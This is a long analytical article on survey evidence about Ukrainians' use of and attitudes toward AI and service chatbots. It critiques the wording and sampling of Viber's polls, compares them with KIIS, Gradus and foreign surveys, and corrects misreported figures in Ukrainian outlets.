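In the first row, the negative share is about 34% in the poll (0.27 × 60% + 0.73 × 24%) and about 47% in the country (0.63 × 60% + 0.37 × 24%). Viber would have understated it by 13 points, and "rather negative" could well be the most common view in the country instead of the second most common. In the middle row, both groups have the same views, so their proportions don't affect the result. The last row would apply if people who don't use AI were mostly indifferent.

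The published figures don't rule out any of these. With KIIS's mix of users and non-users, the rather negative share would be about 67% if every non-user in Viber's poll was rather negative, and about 17% if none was.

Some evidence supports the first row. Early in 2025, KIIS asked whether AI was bringing people closer to a better future or to serious problems, and 39% chose the better future while 45% chose problems, according to dev.ua's *Only 26% of Ukrainians have experience in practical use of AI* (2025). Among people aged 18 to 29, who use AI most, 63% were optimistic and 30% pessimistic. Younger people in the Gradus survey were also more often positive or neutral about companies' bots. This evidence is indirect because both comparisons are between age groups, and young people who have never used ChatGPT may be as relaxed about it as those who have. KIIS also asked about AI's effect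 on the future in general, not about everyday services such as parcel-tracking bots.

The reasons people gave for not using AI suggest a smaller difference. In Viber's 2025 poll, 43% of those who had never used AI tools said they were "fine as is", 25% had had no opportunity, and 23% weren't sure what they would use AI for, according to UNN. These answers sound more like indifference than hostility. People who had tried AI and stopped had sharper complaints: 31% worried about privacy or data security, 30% had not found the results very useful, and 29% didn't trust the information. Viber's sample seems to be missing mainly people who have never used AI, and they may be less critical of it than those who tried it and stopped.

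Many of them might not have picked a side. A villager who has never encountered a bot, for example, might have chosen "can't answer", as 13% of respondents did. Including more such people in the sample could enlarge that group without adding negative answers.

Only 15% of Gradus's respondents didn't use AI. If the invented percentages in the first row of the table held for its sample, about 29% would have disapproved of bots. Gradus's actual figure was about a third. This is a weak test, because Gradus asked a different question and it's unclear which respondents the third is a share of, but it gives no sign that negative answers become rarer as AI use rises.

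The share of all Ukrainians who would tick "rather negative" is probably a few points above 34%. It would reach 47% only if non-users were two and a half times as likely as users to object and still made up 63% of adults in November, as KIIS had found earlier. If they were down to half of adults by then, the same ratio would give 42%.

### How the wording moves the answers

Even a perfectly representative group of respondents would have had to answer the question as Viber wrote it, with a reason attached to each opinion. This wording probably boosted "neutral" more than the other options, because its reason was "the main thing is that it works well". Almost everybody agrees with that, whether they like their bank's chatbot or are frustrated by it.

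The poll had no "very negative" option, so someone who can't stand bots would presumably tick "rather negative", the only negative answer. The size of the negative group may therefore be about right, but the 34% combines people who would slightly prefer a cashier with people who would change banks to avoid a bot. A company deciding whether to keep its call centre would want to know how many there are of each.

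The order of the answers may also have affected the results. People reading a list on a screen tend to favour the options near the top. 24 Канал printed the answers from the largest share to the smallest, which may or may not be the order respondents saw.

The Gradus survey gives a rough idea of how much all this matters. Like Viber's poll, it found that about a third disapproved of business bots and preferred a person, but half were positive, compared with 16% in Viber's poll. If Gradus's shares add up to 100%, only about 17% were neutral or unsure, compared with 50% in Viber's poll. The main difference therefore seems to be some 33 or 34 points that were "neutral" or "can't answer" in Viber's poll but "positive" in Gradus's.

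Differences between the samples don't easily explain this gap. Gradus's respondents were younger and more urban than the country as a whole and used AI more than Viber's did, which could have made them keener on bots, but then fewer of them should have been negative too. A simpler explanation is that Viber's wording led mildly positive people to choose a neutral answer, while people who wanted to deal with a person had a clear answer to choose in both surveys. Gradus also asked about bots already in use rather than about introducing AI more widely, which may explain part of the gap.

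If this is right, the 34% is the more reliable of Viber's two main findings on attitudes, and the 16% reflects the answer options more than Ukrainians' attitudes. The agreement on a third could still be a coincidence if differences in sample and wording cancelled out.

Viber could settle much of this at almost no cost. It could show half of its respondents the November answer options and the other half a plain scale from "very positive" to "very negative", with a separate question about reasons and the options in random order. Even with 2,000 answers, a difference as large as the one between the Viber and Gradus results would be clear. Viber could also publish the attitudes of AI users and non-users separately, which would replace the invented percentages with real ones. If it asked the same people about their attitudes and their use of AI in November, it already has this data.

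## Whether Ukrainians use AI more than a year ago

More Ukrainians use AI now than in September 2025, though the figures 24 Канал published appear to show a fall. The outlet printed the November 2026 answers about what people mainly use AI for next to figures from Viber's September 2025 poll. The share who use AI to search for information appears to fall from 81% to 46%, for work from 37% to 6%, and for medical advice from 27% to 2%. These apparent declines come from changes in how Viber asked the question and calculated the shares.

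### From 81% to 46%

The 81% is a share of the respondents who used AI, as Root-Nation and dev.ua both reported. It couldn't be a share of everyone, because only 58% of respondents used AI at all. The 46%, by contrast, is a share of everyone who answered. Putting the older figure on the same base takes one multiplication:

81% of 58% = 0.81 × 0.58 ≈ 47%

So about 47% of all respondents searched with AI in September 2025, and at least 46% did in November 2026.

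The 46% is a minimum because of the number of answers Viber allowed. In 2025, users could tick as many purposes as they liked, and the shares add up to 280%, so the average user ticked 2.8. In 2026 they apparently had to choose one. An accountant who uses ChatGPT to look up tax rules, draft letters to clients and ask about her back pain could have ticked search, work, emails and medical advice in 2025, but would have counted towards only one of these in 2026.

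Another 27% of respondents use AI mainly for something other than search, but many of them presumably search with it too. The share of respondents who searched with AI in November was therefore between 46% and 73%. If at least 2% of all respondents search with AI but use it mainly for something else, the share has risen since 2025. If four in five AI users still search with it, as in 2025, the share is about 59%.

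The table does the same conversion for the other purposes. The middle column is the printed 2025 figure multiplied by 0.58.

| Purpose | 2025, share of AI users (several answers) | 2025, share of all respondents | 2026, share of all respondents (main purpose only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 81% | 47% | 46% |
| Work | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| Study | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Ideas and inspiration | 31% | 18% | 2% |
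| Medical advice | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| Entertainment | 24% | 14% | 3% |
| Identifying an object from a photo | 22% | 13% | 1% |
| Writing emails and long messages | 18% | 10% | 1% |

For work and study, a large gap remains after the conversion. The switch to a single answer could explain all of it, since people often use AI for work without that being their main use, but a real decline is also possible. The share of respondents who use AI for work could be anywhere from 6% to 73%, which is too wide a range to tell whether it is above or below 21%.

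24 Канал mentions that the number of answers changed but not that the older percentages exclude everyone who didn't use AI, so even a careful reader would get only part of the explanation.

### Viber's poll of September 2025

The better comparison is between the shares of people who use AI at all. In the 2025 poll, 42% of respondents didn't use AI: 21% had never used it, 12% didn't know what it was, and 9% had tried it and stopped.

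24 Канал gave the earlier share of non-users as 39% rather than 42%, because it reported that 9% didn't know what AI was. UNN, Root-Nation and dev.ua all reported 12% at the time, and the answers add up to 100% only with that figure. The error makes the growth in AI use since then look smaller. The share of non-users fell from 42% to 27% or 28%, a drop of 14 or 15 points, but starting from 39% the drop would be only 11 or 12.

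Some people who answered "I don't know what it is" may still have heard of AI tools. When Viber asked which ones people had heard of, 85% chose ChatGPT, 64% Google's Gemini, 20% Microsoft Copilot, 11% Midjourney and 8% Claude. Only 3% had heard of none of the tools listed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 9% of respondents recognised the name of an AI tool but said they didn't know what AI tools were. They may have seen ChatGPT mentioned in the news without learning what it does.

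Viber asked people who didn't use AI what was stopping them, and let them give several reasons. Those who had tried it and stopped mostly mentioned privacy, poor results and distrust. In the same group, 16% said they didn't know how it worked, 11% found it difficult to use, and 11% said it hadn't answered their questions.

People who had never used AI were most often content without it, but 17% didn't know how it worked, 16% didn't want to pay, 14% didn't know which tools existed or where to find them, and 5% didn't know how to register.

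Several of these obstacles have shrunk since then, at least for Viber users. In February 2026 the company added its folder of assistants, which it presented as a way to deal with household and work questions without switching apps, according to dev.ua's *Rakuten Viber launches five AI assistants for different situations in the app*. Viber added ChatGPT in June. People who had never looked for an AI tool, or thought they would have to pay for one, could now find one in an app they already used.

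This may have led some people to start using AI, though nobody seems to have published how many Ukrainians use either feature. If it did, AI use would also have grown faster among Viber's respondents than in the rest of the country.

### How comparable the two Viber polls are

The fall in non-users from 42% to 27% or 28% is much better evidence than the figures for each purpose, but Viber asked about non-use differently each time. In 2025 it asked directly whether people used any AI tools. In 2026 it asked what they primarily used AI for and offered "do not use AI" as one of ten options.

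The 2026 wording probably produces slightly more users than the 2025 wording. In 2025, someone who had asked ChatGPT only two questions could answer "I have tried AI tools, but I don't use them". In 2026, he had to either say that he doesn't use AI or name what he had used it for. Someone who only reads the AI summary above search results might not think of herself as using an AI tool, but could still choose "searching for information".

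The 2025 results give an idea of how much this could matter. If all of the 9% who had tried AI and stopped were counted as users, the share of users in 2025 would rise from 58% to 67%, and the growth since then would be only 5 or 6 points. But most people who have given up on AI would presumably say they don't use it, so the real growth among Viber's respondents is probably closer to 15 points than to 5.

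AI users are also overrepresented in Viber's polls. This distorts a single poll's figures more than a trend, because a constant skew largely cancels out when polls are compared. But Viber hasn't published the makeup of its November sample, so it's unclear whether the skew has changed.

### An older Viber poll

Viber had asked about AI before, in a poll of more than 20,000 users that ITC.ua reported. The poll took place before September 2025, but the year is uncertain, so it can't be used to work out a rate of growth. Viber asked whether people had started using AI in their work and studies:

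- I don't know what it is: 47%
- I don't use it, I do better on my own: 27%
- Sometimes, to find information or create content: 19%
- Yes, all the time: 5%
- I don't use it because my workplace or school is strict about AI: 2%

The 24% who used AI for work or study can't be compared directly with the 58% who used it in September 2025, because the 58% includes people who used it only for recipes or entertainment. Viber didn't publish the share who used AI for work, study or both in 2025, but it was between 21% and 42% of all respondents. It was 21% (37% of users) if everyone who used AI for study also used it for work, and 42% (72% of users) if nobody did both.

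The older figure of 24% is within that range, so the polls are consistent with anything from a slight fall to an 18-point rise. A rise is more likely, because the lower end would require everyone who used AI to study to have used it for work too.

The share who didn't know what AI was seems to have fallen even more sharply, from 47% to 12%. Some of that drop is probably real. But the older poll had no suitable answer for a pensioner who neither works nor studies, or for someone who had never tried AI, so "I don't know what it is" may have been their closest option.

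### The two KIIS surveys

The best evidence of growth comes from KIIS, which asked random samples of adults much the same question by telephone in 2025 and 2026. It interviewed 1,029 people between 14 February and 4 March 2025, according to *Most Ukrainians have never used artificial intelligence, survey finds*. It surveyed a similar number about eleven months later, in January 2026.

| Answer | Early 2025 | January 2026 | Change in points |
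|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily or almost daily | 12% | 17% | +5 |
| Use it several times a week | 5% | 10% | +5 |
| Use it less often | 9% | 10% | +1 |
| Tried it but don't use it | 9% | 12% | +3 |
| Know about it but have never used it | 52% | 41% | −11 |
| Hearing about it for the first time | 12% | 10% | −2 |

Regular users rose from 17% to 27%. All users together rose from 26% to 37%, and non-users, counting those who had tried AI and stopped, fell from 73% to 63%. (The 2025 figures add up to 99% because of rounding.)

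The ten-point rise in the share of regular users has a margin of error of about four points at these sample sizes, so the true increase was probably between 6 and 14 points. KIIS called the pace of growth moderate, which seems to slightly understate an increase of more than half in under a year.

Nearly all of the growth was in regular use. The share of occasional users hardly changed, although the people in that group probably did, as some began using AI every week and others tried it for the first time. The share of adults who had ever tried AI rose from 35% to 49%. In each year, about a quarter of them had stopped, so newcomers don't seem to have been any more or less likely to stop than earlier users.

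### Why some reports showed almost no growth

dev.ua's *90% of Ukrainians know about AI* reported the same KIIS surveys very differently. It gave the share of regular users as 27%, compared with 26% a year earlier, and wrote that the share of people who don't use AI had fallen by only 1%, from 64% to 63%. All four numbers come from KIIS, but they measure different things:

| Group | Early 2025 | January 2026 |
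|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 17% | **27%** |
| All users, including occasional ones | **26%** | 37% |
| People who have never used AI | **64%** | 51% |
| All non-users, including those who stopped | 73% | **63%** |

Bold marks the figures dev.ua compared. The site compared all users in 2025 with only the regular users in 2026, which hid ten points of growth. It also compared the 2025 share of people who had never used AI with a 2026 share that includes the 12% who had tried it and stopped.

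Reports on the 2025 survey, including dev.ua's, described the 64% as people who don't use AI and listed the 9% who had stopped separately. In 2026 the headline figure for non-users included people who had stopped, so comparing the two headline figures gives a misleading change of one point. The article's headline also wrongly states that only 37% have used AI at least once. That is the share who use it now, and another 12% have tried it.

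The article's other figures also contradict its claim. Regular use rose from 21% to 36% among people aged 30 to 44 and from 9% to 25% among those aged 45 to 59. Total regular use could hardly have risen by one point if it rose by 15 and 16 points in two large age groups and fell in none. Komersant Ukrainian and Kravchenko reported the correct increase, from 17% to 27%.

### Who started using AI

The growth came mostly from middle-aged people. Regular use among 18- to 29-year-olds rose only from 54% to 58%, a change that chance could easily produce in a group of perhaps 150 or 200 respondents. Among people aged 60 and over, it more than doubled, from 4% to 9%, but nine in ten still don't use AI every week.

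People in their forties and fifties are becoming familiar with AI at about the time banks and offices are introducing it. This matters for reading Viber's poll because they are more likely than students to deal with a bank about a mortgage or with the state about a parent's pension.

Education seems to have become much more closely linked to AI use. In early 2025 KIIS found no clear link between the two. By January 2026, 42% of people with higher education were regular users, twice the share of a year before, while the shares in the less educated groups that Kravchenko lists were 7% and 14%. Graduates therefore account for most of the increase. A telephone survey may reach too many graduates, and if they made up more of the sample in 2026 than in 2025, part of the overall rise would be an artefact. But that can't explain why use doubled among graduates.

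Regular use also grew outside the big cities. In early 2025 it was 9% in villages and 13% in towns of up to 20,000, and a year later it was 18% in villages and small towns together. In cities of more than half a million people, it rose from 25% to 37% over the same period. Use grew proportionally faster in the countryside, but the gap in percentage points has not closed.

### Use by late 2026

KIIS ran its second survey ten months before Viber published its November poll, and there seems to be no later survey with a random sample. If use kept growing at the pace KIIS measured, about one percentage point a month, roughly 47% of adults would have been using AI by November 2026.

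Viber's results can provide a second estimate. If KIIS's 37% was the true share of adults using AI in 2025, AI users were about 2.35 times as likely as non-users to answer Viber's poll that year. The November 2026 poll had about 2.6 users for every non-user. If users were still 2.35 times as likely to answer, the population had about 2.6 / 2.35 = 1.1 users for every non-user, so about 53% of adults used AI.

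The two estimates aren't independent, since both start from KIIS's 37%, and the face-to-face interviews for Detector Media suggest that this figure may be too low. The estimates also assume that growth or skew stayed constant, which nobody has checked. Still, a reasonable guess is that about half of Ukrainian adults used AI in late 2026, and unless growth stopped suddenly after January, use was higher than a year before.

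### Whether attitudes have changed as well

None of this shows whether Ukrainians have become more or less willing to deal with AI in shops, banks and state services. Viber doesn't seem to have published any earlier figure on that question. Its September 2025 results cover which tools people knew, whether and why they used them, and what they thought of Viber's chat summaries.

The older poll came slightly closer by asking whether AI could replace the respondent's profession. Of those who answered, 51% said it wouldn't affect them, and 31% thought it might but didn't know how or when. Another 11% expected it in the distant future, and 7% said AI would be able to replace them and that they were learning to do things it can't. But people who feel secure in their jobs may still dislike their bank's bot, so these answers can't serve as a baseline for the 34%.

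Growing use of AI is a poor substitute for the missing figure because it could shift attitudes either way. Someone who started using ChatGPT in the spring may be more relaxed about a bank's chatbot because she is used to typing questions to a program, or less patient with it because she knows how much better a chatbot can be.

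## Whether Ukrainians are more wary than people elsewhere

There is no good evidence that Ukrainians are warier of service bots than people in other countries. Surveys elsewhere often find that well over a third of people prefer dealing with a human, but most of those surveys don't offer the neutral answer that 37% of Viber's respondents chose. The survey most like Viber's found fewer negative answers, though it asked about different services.

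### Preferring a person

In October 2025 the polling company OnePoll asked 6,000 people whether they would rather speak to a real person or AI when contacting various kinds of business. For local services, 85% chose a person, and for healthcare 89% did, according to ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025). When the survey was repeated in May 2026, 85% preferred a person for contacting a business and 5% preferred AI, according to AnswerConnect (2026), which sells a phone-answering service staffed by people.

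These shares are far above Viber's 34%, but OnePoll's question named only two choices. Viber found 16% positive, so if all the neutral and undecided Ukrainians had picked a person when pressed, the share would have been 84%, almost the same as OnePoll's. Some would surely have picked the bot, so Ukrainians may be less wary than OnePoll's respondents, but Viber's figures aren't enough to tell.

Offering a middle option can greatly change the results. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whether they would rely on a human, AI or both to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Of those polled, 81% wanted both, 14% only a human and 3% only AI. Without the option of both, many of the 81% would presumably have chosen the human.

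Other surveys measured whether people want to be able to reach a person, which they can want without minding bots. YouGov questioned 2,158 adults in Great Britain online in October 2025. Of these, 83% said having human support available was important when choosing a financial provider, and 61% said they would be likely to switch if theirs removed it and became fully digital. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that over 73% of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). In a survey by Gartner (2026), 87% of customers called the option of a human agent essential.

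A Ukrainian who chose "neutral" could agree with all of these. Nobody seems to have asked Ukrainians the same thing. The nearest figure is the 21% who told KIIS that a telephone number mattered in an e-service, but respondents could choose only three features, so many who would like a number may have left it out.

Some surveys also ask about situations where something has gone wrong. The German digital association Bitkom asked online shoppers about problems such as a defective product or a missing order confirmation. Its *Kundenservice beim Online-Shopping* (2025) reports that 62% wanted a person they could reach quickly and 36% wanted a chatbot. EOS, a debt collection company, surveyed people in 11 European countries, and 80% of those who had had trouble paying wanted a person involved, according to EconoTimes' *EOS Survey Finds Young Customers Value AI's Speed and Availability* (2026).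 Viber didn't specify a situation, so its respondents may have been thinking of anything from a lost card to a shopping list.

Money is the one area where Ukrainians might be more cautious. In a Bitkom survey of 1,004 people in Germany, 27% could imagine leaving most of their financial decisions to AI in the future, according to aidaq's *25% want AI to make decisions about their personal finances* (2026). In Visa's survey, only 10% of Ukrainians would trust an AI agent to make a payment. But imagining future use is easier than trusting AI with a payment. Many respondents in Germany were also wary, with 49% rejecting AI in financial matters on principle.

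### The survey most like Viber's

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* comes closest to Viber's poll because it let people stay neutral. In June and July 2025, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. It asked them how much better or worse different sectors' use of generative AI would make their experience of dealing with those sectors. They could also answer "neither better nor worse" or say they didn't know.

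| | Six countries, average | Viber's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Better / positive | 29% | 16% |
| Worse / rather negative | 22% | 34% |
| Neutral or don't know | 49% | 50% |

In both surveys, about half of respondents took neither side. Among the rest, optimists outnumbered pessimists in the six countries, while negative answers outnumbered positive ones in Ukraine. Taken at face value, this means Ukrainians are warier than people in those countries.

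The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the Reuters Institute's average includes science, healthcare and search engines, where optimists outnumbered pessimists. For government, one of Viber's examples, pessimists outnumbered optimists. Argentines and Japanese also tended to be more positive about AI than the other nationalities, so the average probably overstates Europeans' enthusiasm.

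The questions differed too. Someone who expects a bank's bot to be as good as its staff would answer "neither better nor worse" in the Reuters Institute survey, but could still say in the Viber poll that he prefers people. When Gradus asked Ukrainians about bots that businesses already use, half were positive and a third disapproved, so positive answers outnumbered negative ones, as in the six countries. However, about a third of answers were negative in both Ukrainian surveys, so a real difference of a few points between Ukraine and the six countries is possible.

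### How many people use AI

KIIS's figures are better than Viber's for comparing AI use across countries, because KIIS called random numbers, while AI users were probably much more likely than others to answer Viber's opt-in poll. Viber found that 58% of its respondents used AI in September 2025. That would put Ukraine ahead of Norway, which had the highest share (56%) mentioned in *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), an article by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

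Poland provides the best comparison. The polling institute CBOS surveyed a random sample of 1,041 adults in May 2026, and 64% had not used generative AI in the previous three months, as Litwin and Czarnecka report in *The use of artificial intelligence* (2026). That leaves about 36% who had, compared with the 37% of Ukrainians who told KIIS in January that they used AI. KIIS's definition was a little looser, because it could include people who had not used AI in the previous three months. But KIIS asked four months earlier, and the face-to-face interviews for Detector Media suggest that KIIS's figure may be too low. Ukrainians probably use AI at least as much as Poles do.

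Americans use AI more than Ukrainians do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the 5,119 adults in a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026 used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. By comparison, 17% of Ukrainians told KIIS that they used AI daily or almost daily. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults in a survey led by Rutgers University had used at least one major AI tool, while the equivalent figure in KIIS's January survey is 49%. The Rutgers figure is higher than Pew's at least partly because it includes people who tried a tool and stopped.

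In the EU, 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before Eurostat's 2025 survey, ranging from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. The survey covered about 330,000 people and asked whether they had used AI tools to create content such as text, images or code, according to Our World in Data (2026). Some people who only ask ChatGPT questions may not think of that as creating content, so the true share could be higher.

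KIIS found that 26% of Ukrainian adults used AI in early 2025. Its sample included people over 74, few of whom use AI, so the gap with the EU average was probably smaller than it appears. Ukraine was further behind the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO) found that 38% and 43% of people, respectively, used generative AI at least occasionally.

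| Where | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Early 2025 | Using AI, however rarely | 26% |
| EU | 2025 | Generative AI in the past three months | 33% |
| Czech Republic | 2025 | Generative AI, at least occasionally | 38% |
| Slovakia | 2025 | Generative AI, at least occasionally | 43% |
| Ukraine | January 2026 | Using AI, however rarely | 37% |
| United States | February 2026 | Using chatbots | About half |
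| Poland | May 2026 | Generative AI in the past three months | About 36% |

AI use is also higher in Germany than in Ukraine. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reports that 58% of people aged 16 and over use AI and 34% use it at least weekly, while KIIS counted 27% of Ukrainians as regular users. A European Central Bank survey, reported in Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026), found weekly use of 44% in the euro area, but it included only people with jobs. Leaving out pensioners raises the figure, so it isn't comparable with KIIS's 27%.

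Figures from 2025 are already out of date. In Latvia, the share of internet users who use AI rose from about 35% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, according to *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026), a release from the national statistics office (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde). Among those aged 45 to 54, it rose from 27% to 56%. KIIS measured a rise of only 11 points in Ukraine between its two surveys.

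Latvia's figures leave out people who are offline, but only about 7% of Ukrainian adults never use the internet, so this can't explain much of the difference. Timing may explain more, because EU countries mostly run this survey in the second quarter, and Latvia's may have caught a surge in the spring of 2026 that came after KIIS's interviews. If Ukraine had a similar surge, well over half of its adults may use AI by now; otherwise, the country has probably fallen further behind.

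### Views of AI in general

Whether people use AI is a poor guide to whether they approve of it. In Pew's survey, about half of Americans used chatbots, but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. They were less gloomy about their own lives, where 23% expected a positive effect and 31% a negative one, according to a summary by the Pew Research Center (2026).

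A Bitkom survey of 1,003 people in Germany found that 42% would rather live without AI. Among those who don't use AI, the share was 58%. Since 58% of Germans do use it, this implies that about 30% of users would also rather live without it.

None of these figures is comparable to Viber's 34%, because someone can fear for her job and privacy and still like using a bot to find a parcel. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, but Pew didn't ask them about a bank's chat. InternetUA cites a Stanford University survey in which more than half of people worldwide were nervous about AI products and services. That seems closer to Viber's question, but "AI products and services" covers ChatGPT and self-driving cars as well as service bots.

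KIIS's question about the future is more comparable to Pew's. In early 2025, 39% of Ukrainians thought AI was bringing a better future and 45% thought it was bringing serious problems. Ukrainians therefore look less pessimistic than Americans, though Pew also offered the answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, which about three in ten chose. Without that option, the American result might have been more balanced or more pessimistic.

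The two countries differ most in what young people think. Among Ukrainians aged 18 to 29, 63% were optimistic. Among Americans of the same age, 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 48% a negative one. They were the most pessimistic American age group, even though most of them use chatbots. Ukrainians who don't use AI are therefore not necessarily more hostile to bots than those who do.

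### Diia, fraud, war and age

Even if Ukrainians aren't unusually wary, conditions in Ukraine could still affect how they feel about bots. The best documented of these conditions is familiarity with Diia. According to KIIS, 59% of Ukrainian adults had used an electronic state service in the past year. Euro Security's undated *Bitkom analysis* reports that in Germany only 13% had ever applied for a public service digitally and 7% had used a chatbot on an authority's website.

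This experience may change how Ukrainians feel about AI, but that is conjecture. It could make them more relaxed about bots, since most people who used e-services were happy with them. It could also make them harder to please, because someone who already gets a certificate with a few taps may see no reason to chat with a bot about it. Surveying the same people about Diia and about bots could test both ideas.

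Phone fraud could make people suspicious of any unfamiliar voice. In Viber's September 2026 poll of more than 36,000 users, 49% ignored calls from unknown numbers and another 10% blocked them straight away, according to LB.ua's *Половина українців не відповідає на дзвінки з незнайомих номерів* (2026). This is evidence of wariness about callers, but the poll wasn't about AI. Fraud might even make bots more attractive, because a customer who fears that the "bank employee" on the phone is a criminal may feel safer typing to the bot in her bank's own app.

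There is slightly more evidence about the war. Displaced people were more likely than others to tell KIIS that an e-service should have a telephone number. The complicated paperwork that comes with moving home may be enough to explain this, and people who want a phone number don't necessarily dislike bots. It is plausible that stress makes people want a human voice, but none of the surveys tested this.

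Emigration has probably left Ukraine with an older population, and older people use AI much less. In Poland, 81% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 8% of seniors. KIIS found a similarly steep drop with age in Ukraine.

The effect on the national figure is small, however. Regular use is about 25 percentage points lower among adults aged 60 and over than among younger adults. If emigration raised the older group's share of the adult population by five points, the national figure would fall by only a little over one point (0.05 × 25). Even if older people were also much more negative about bots, the effect on attitudes would be about the same size. Viber's respondents were also probably not especially old.
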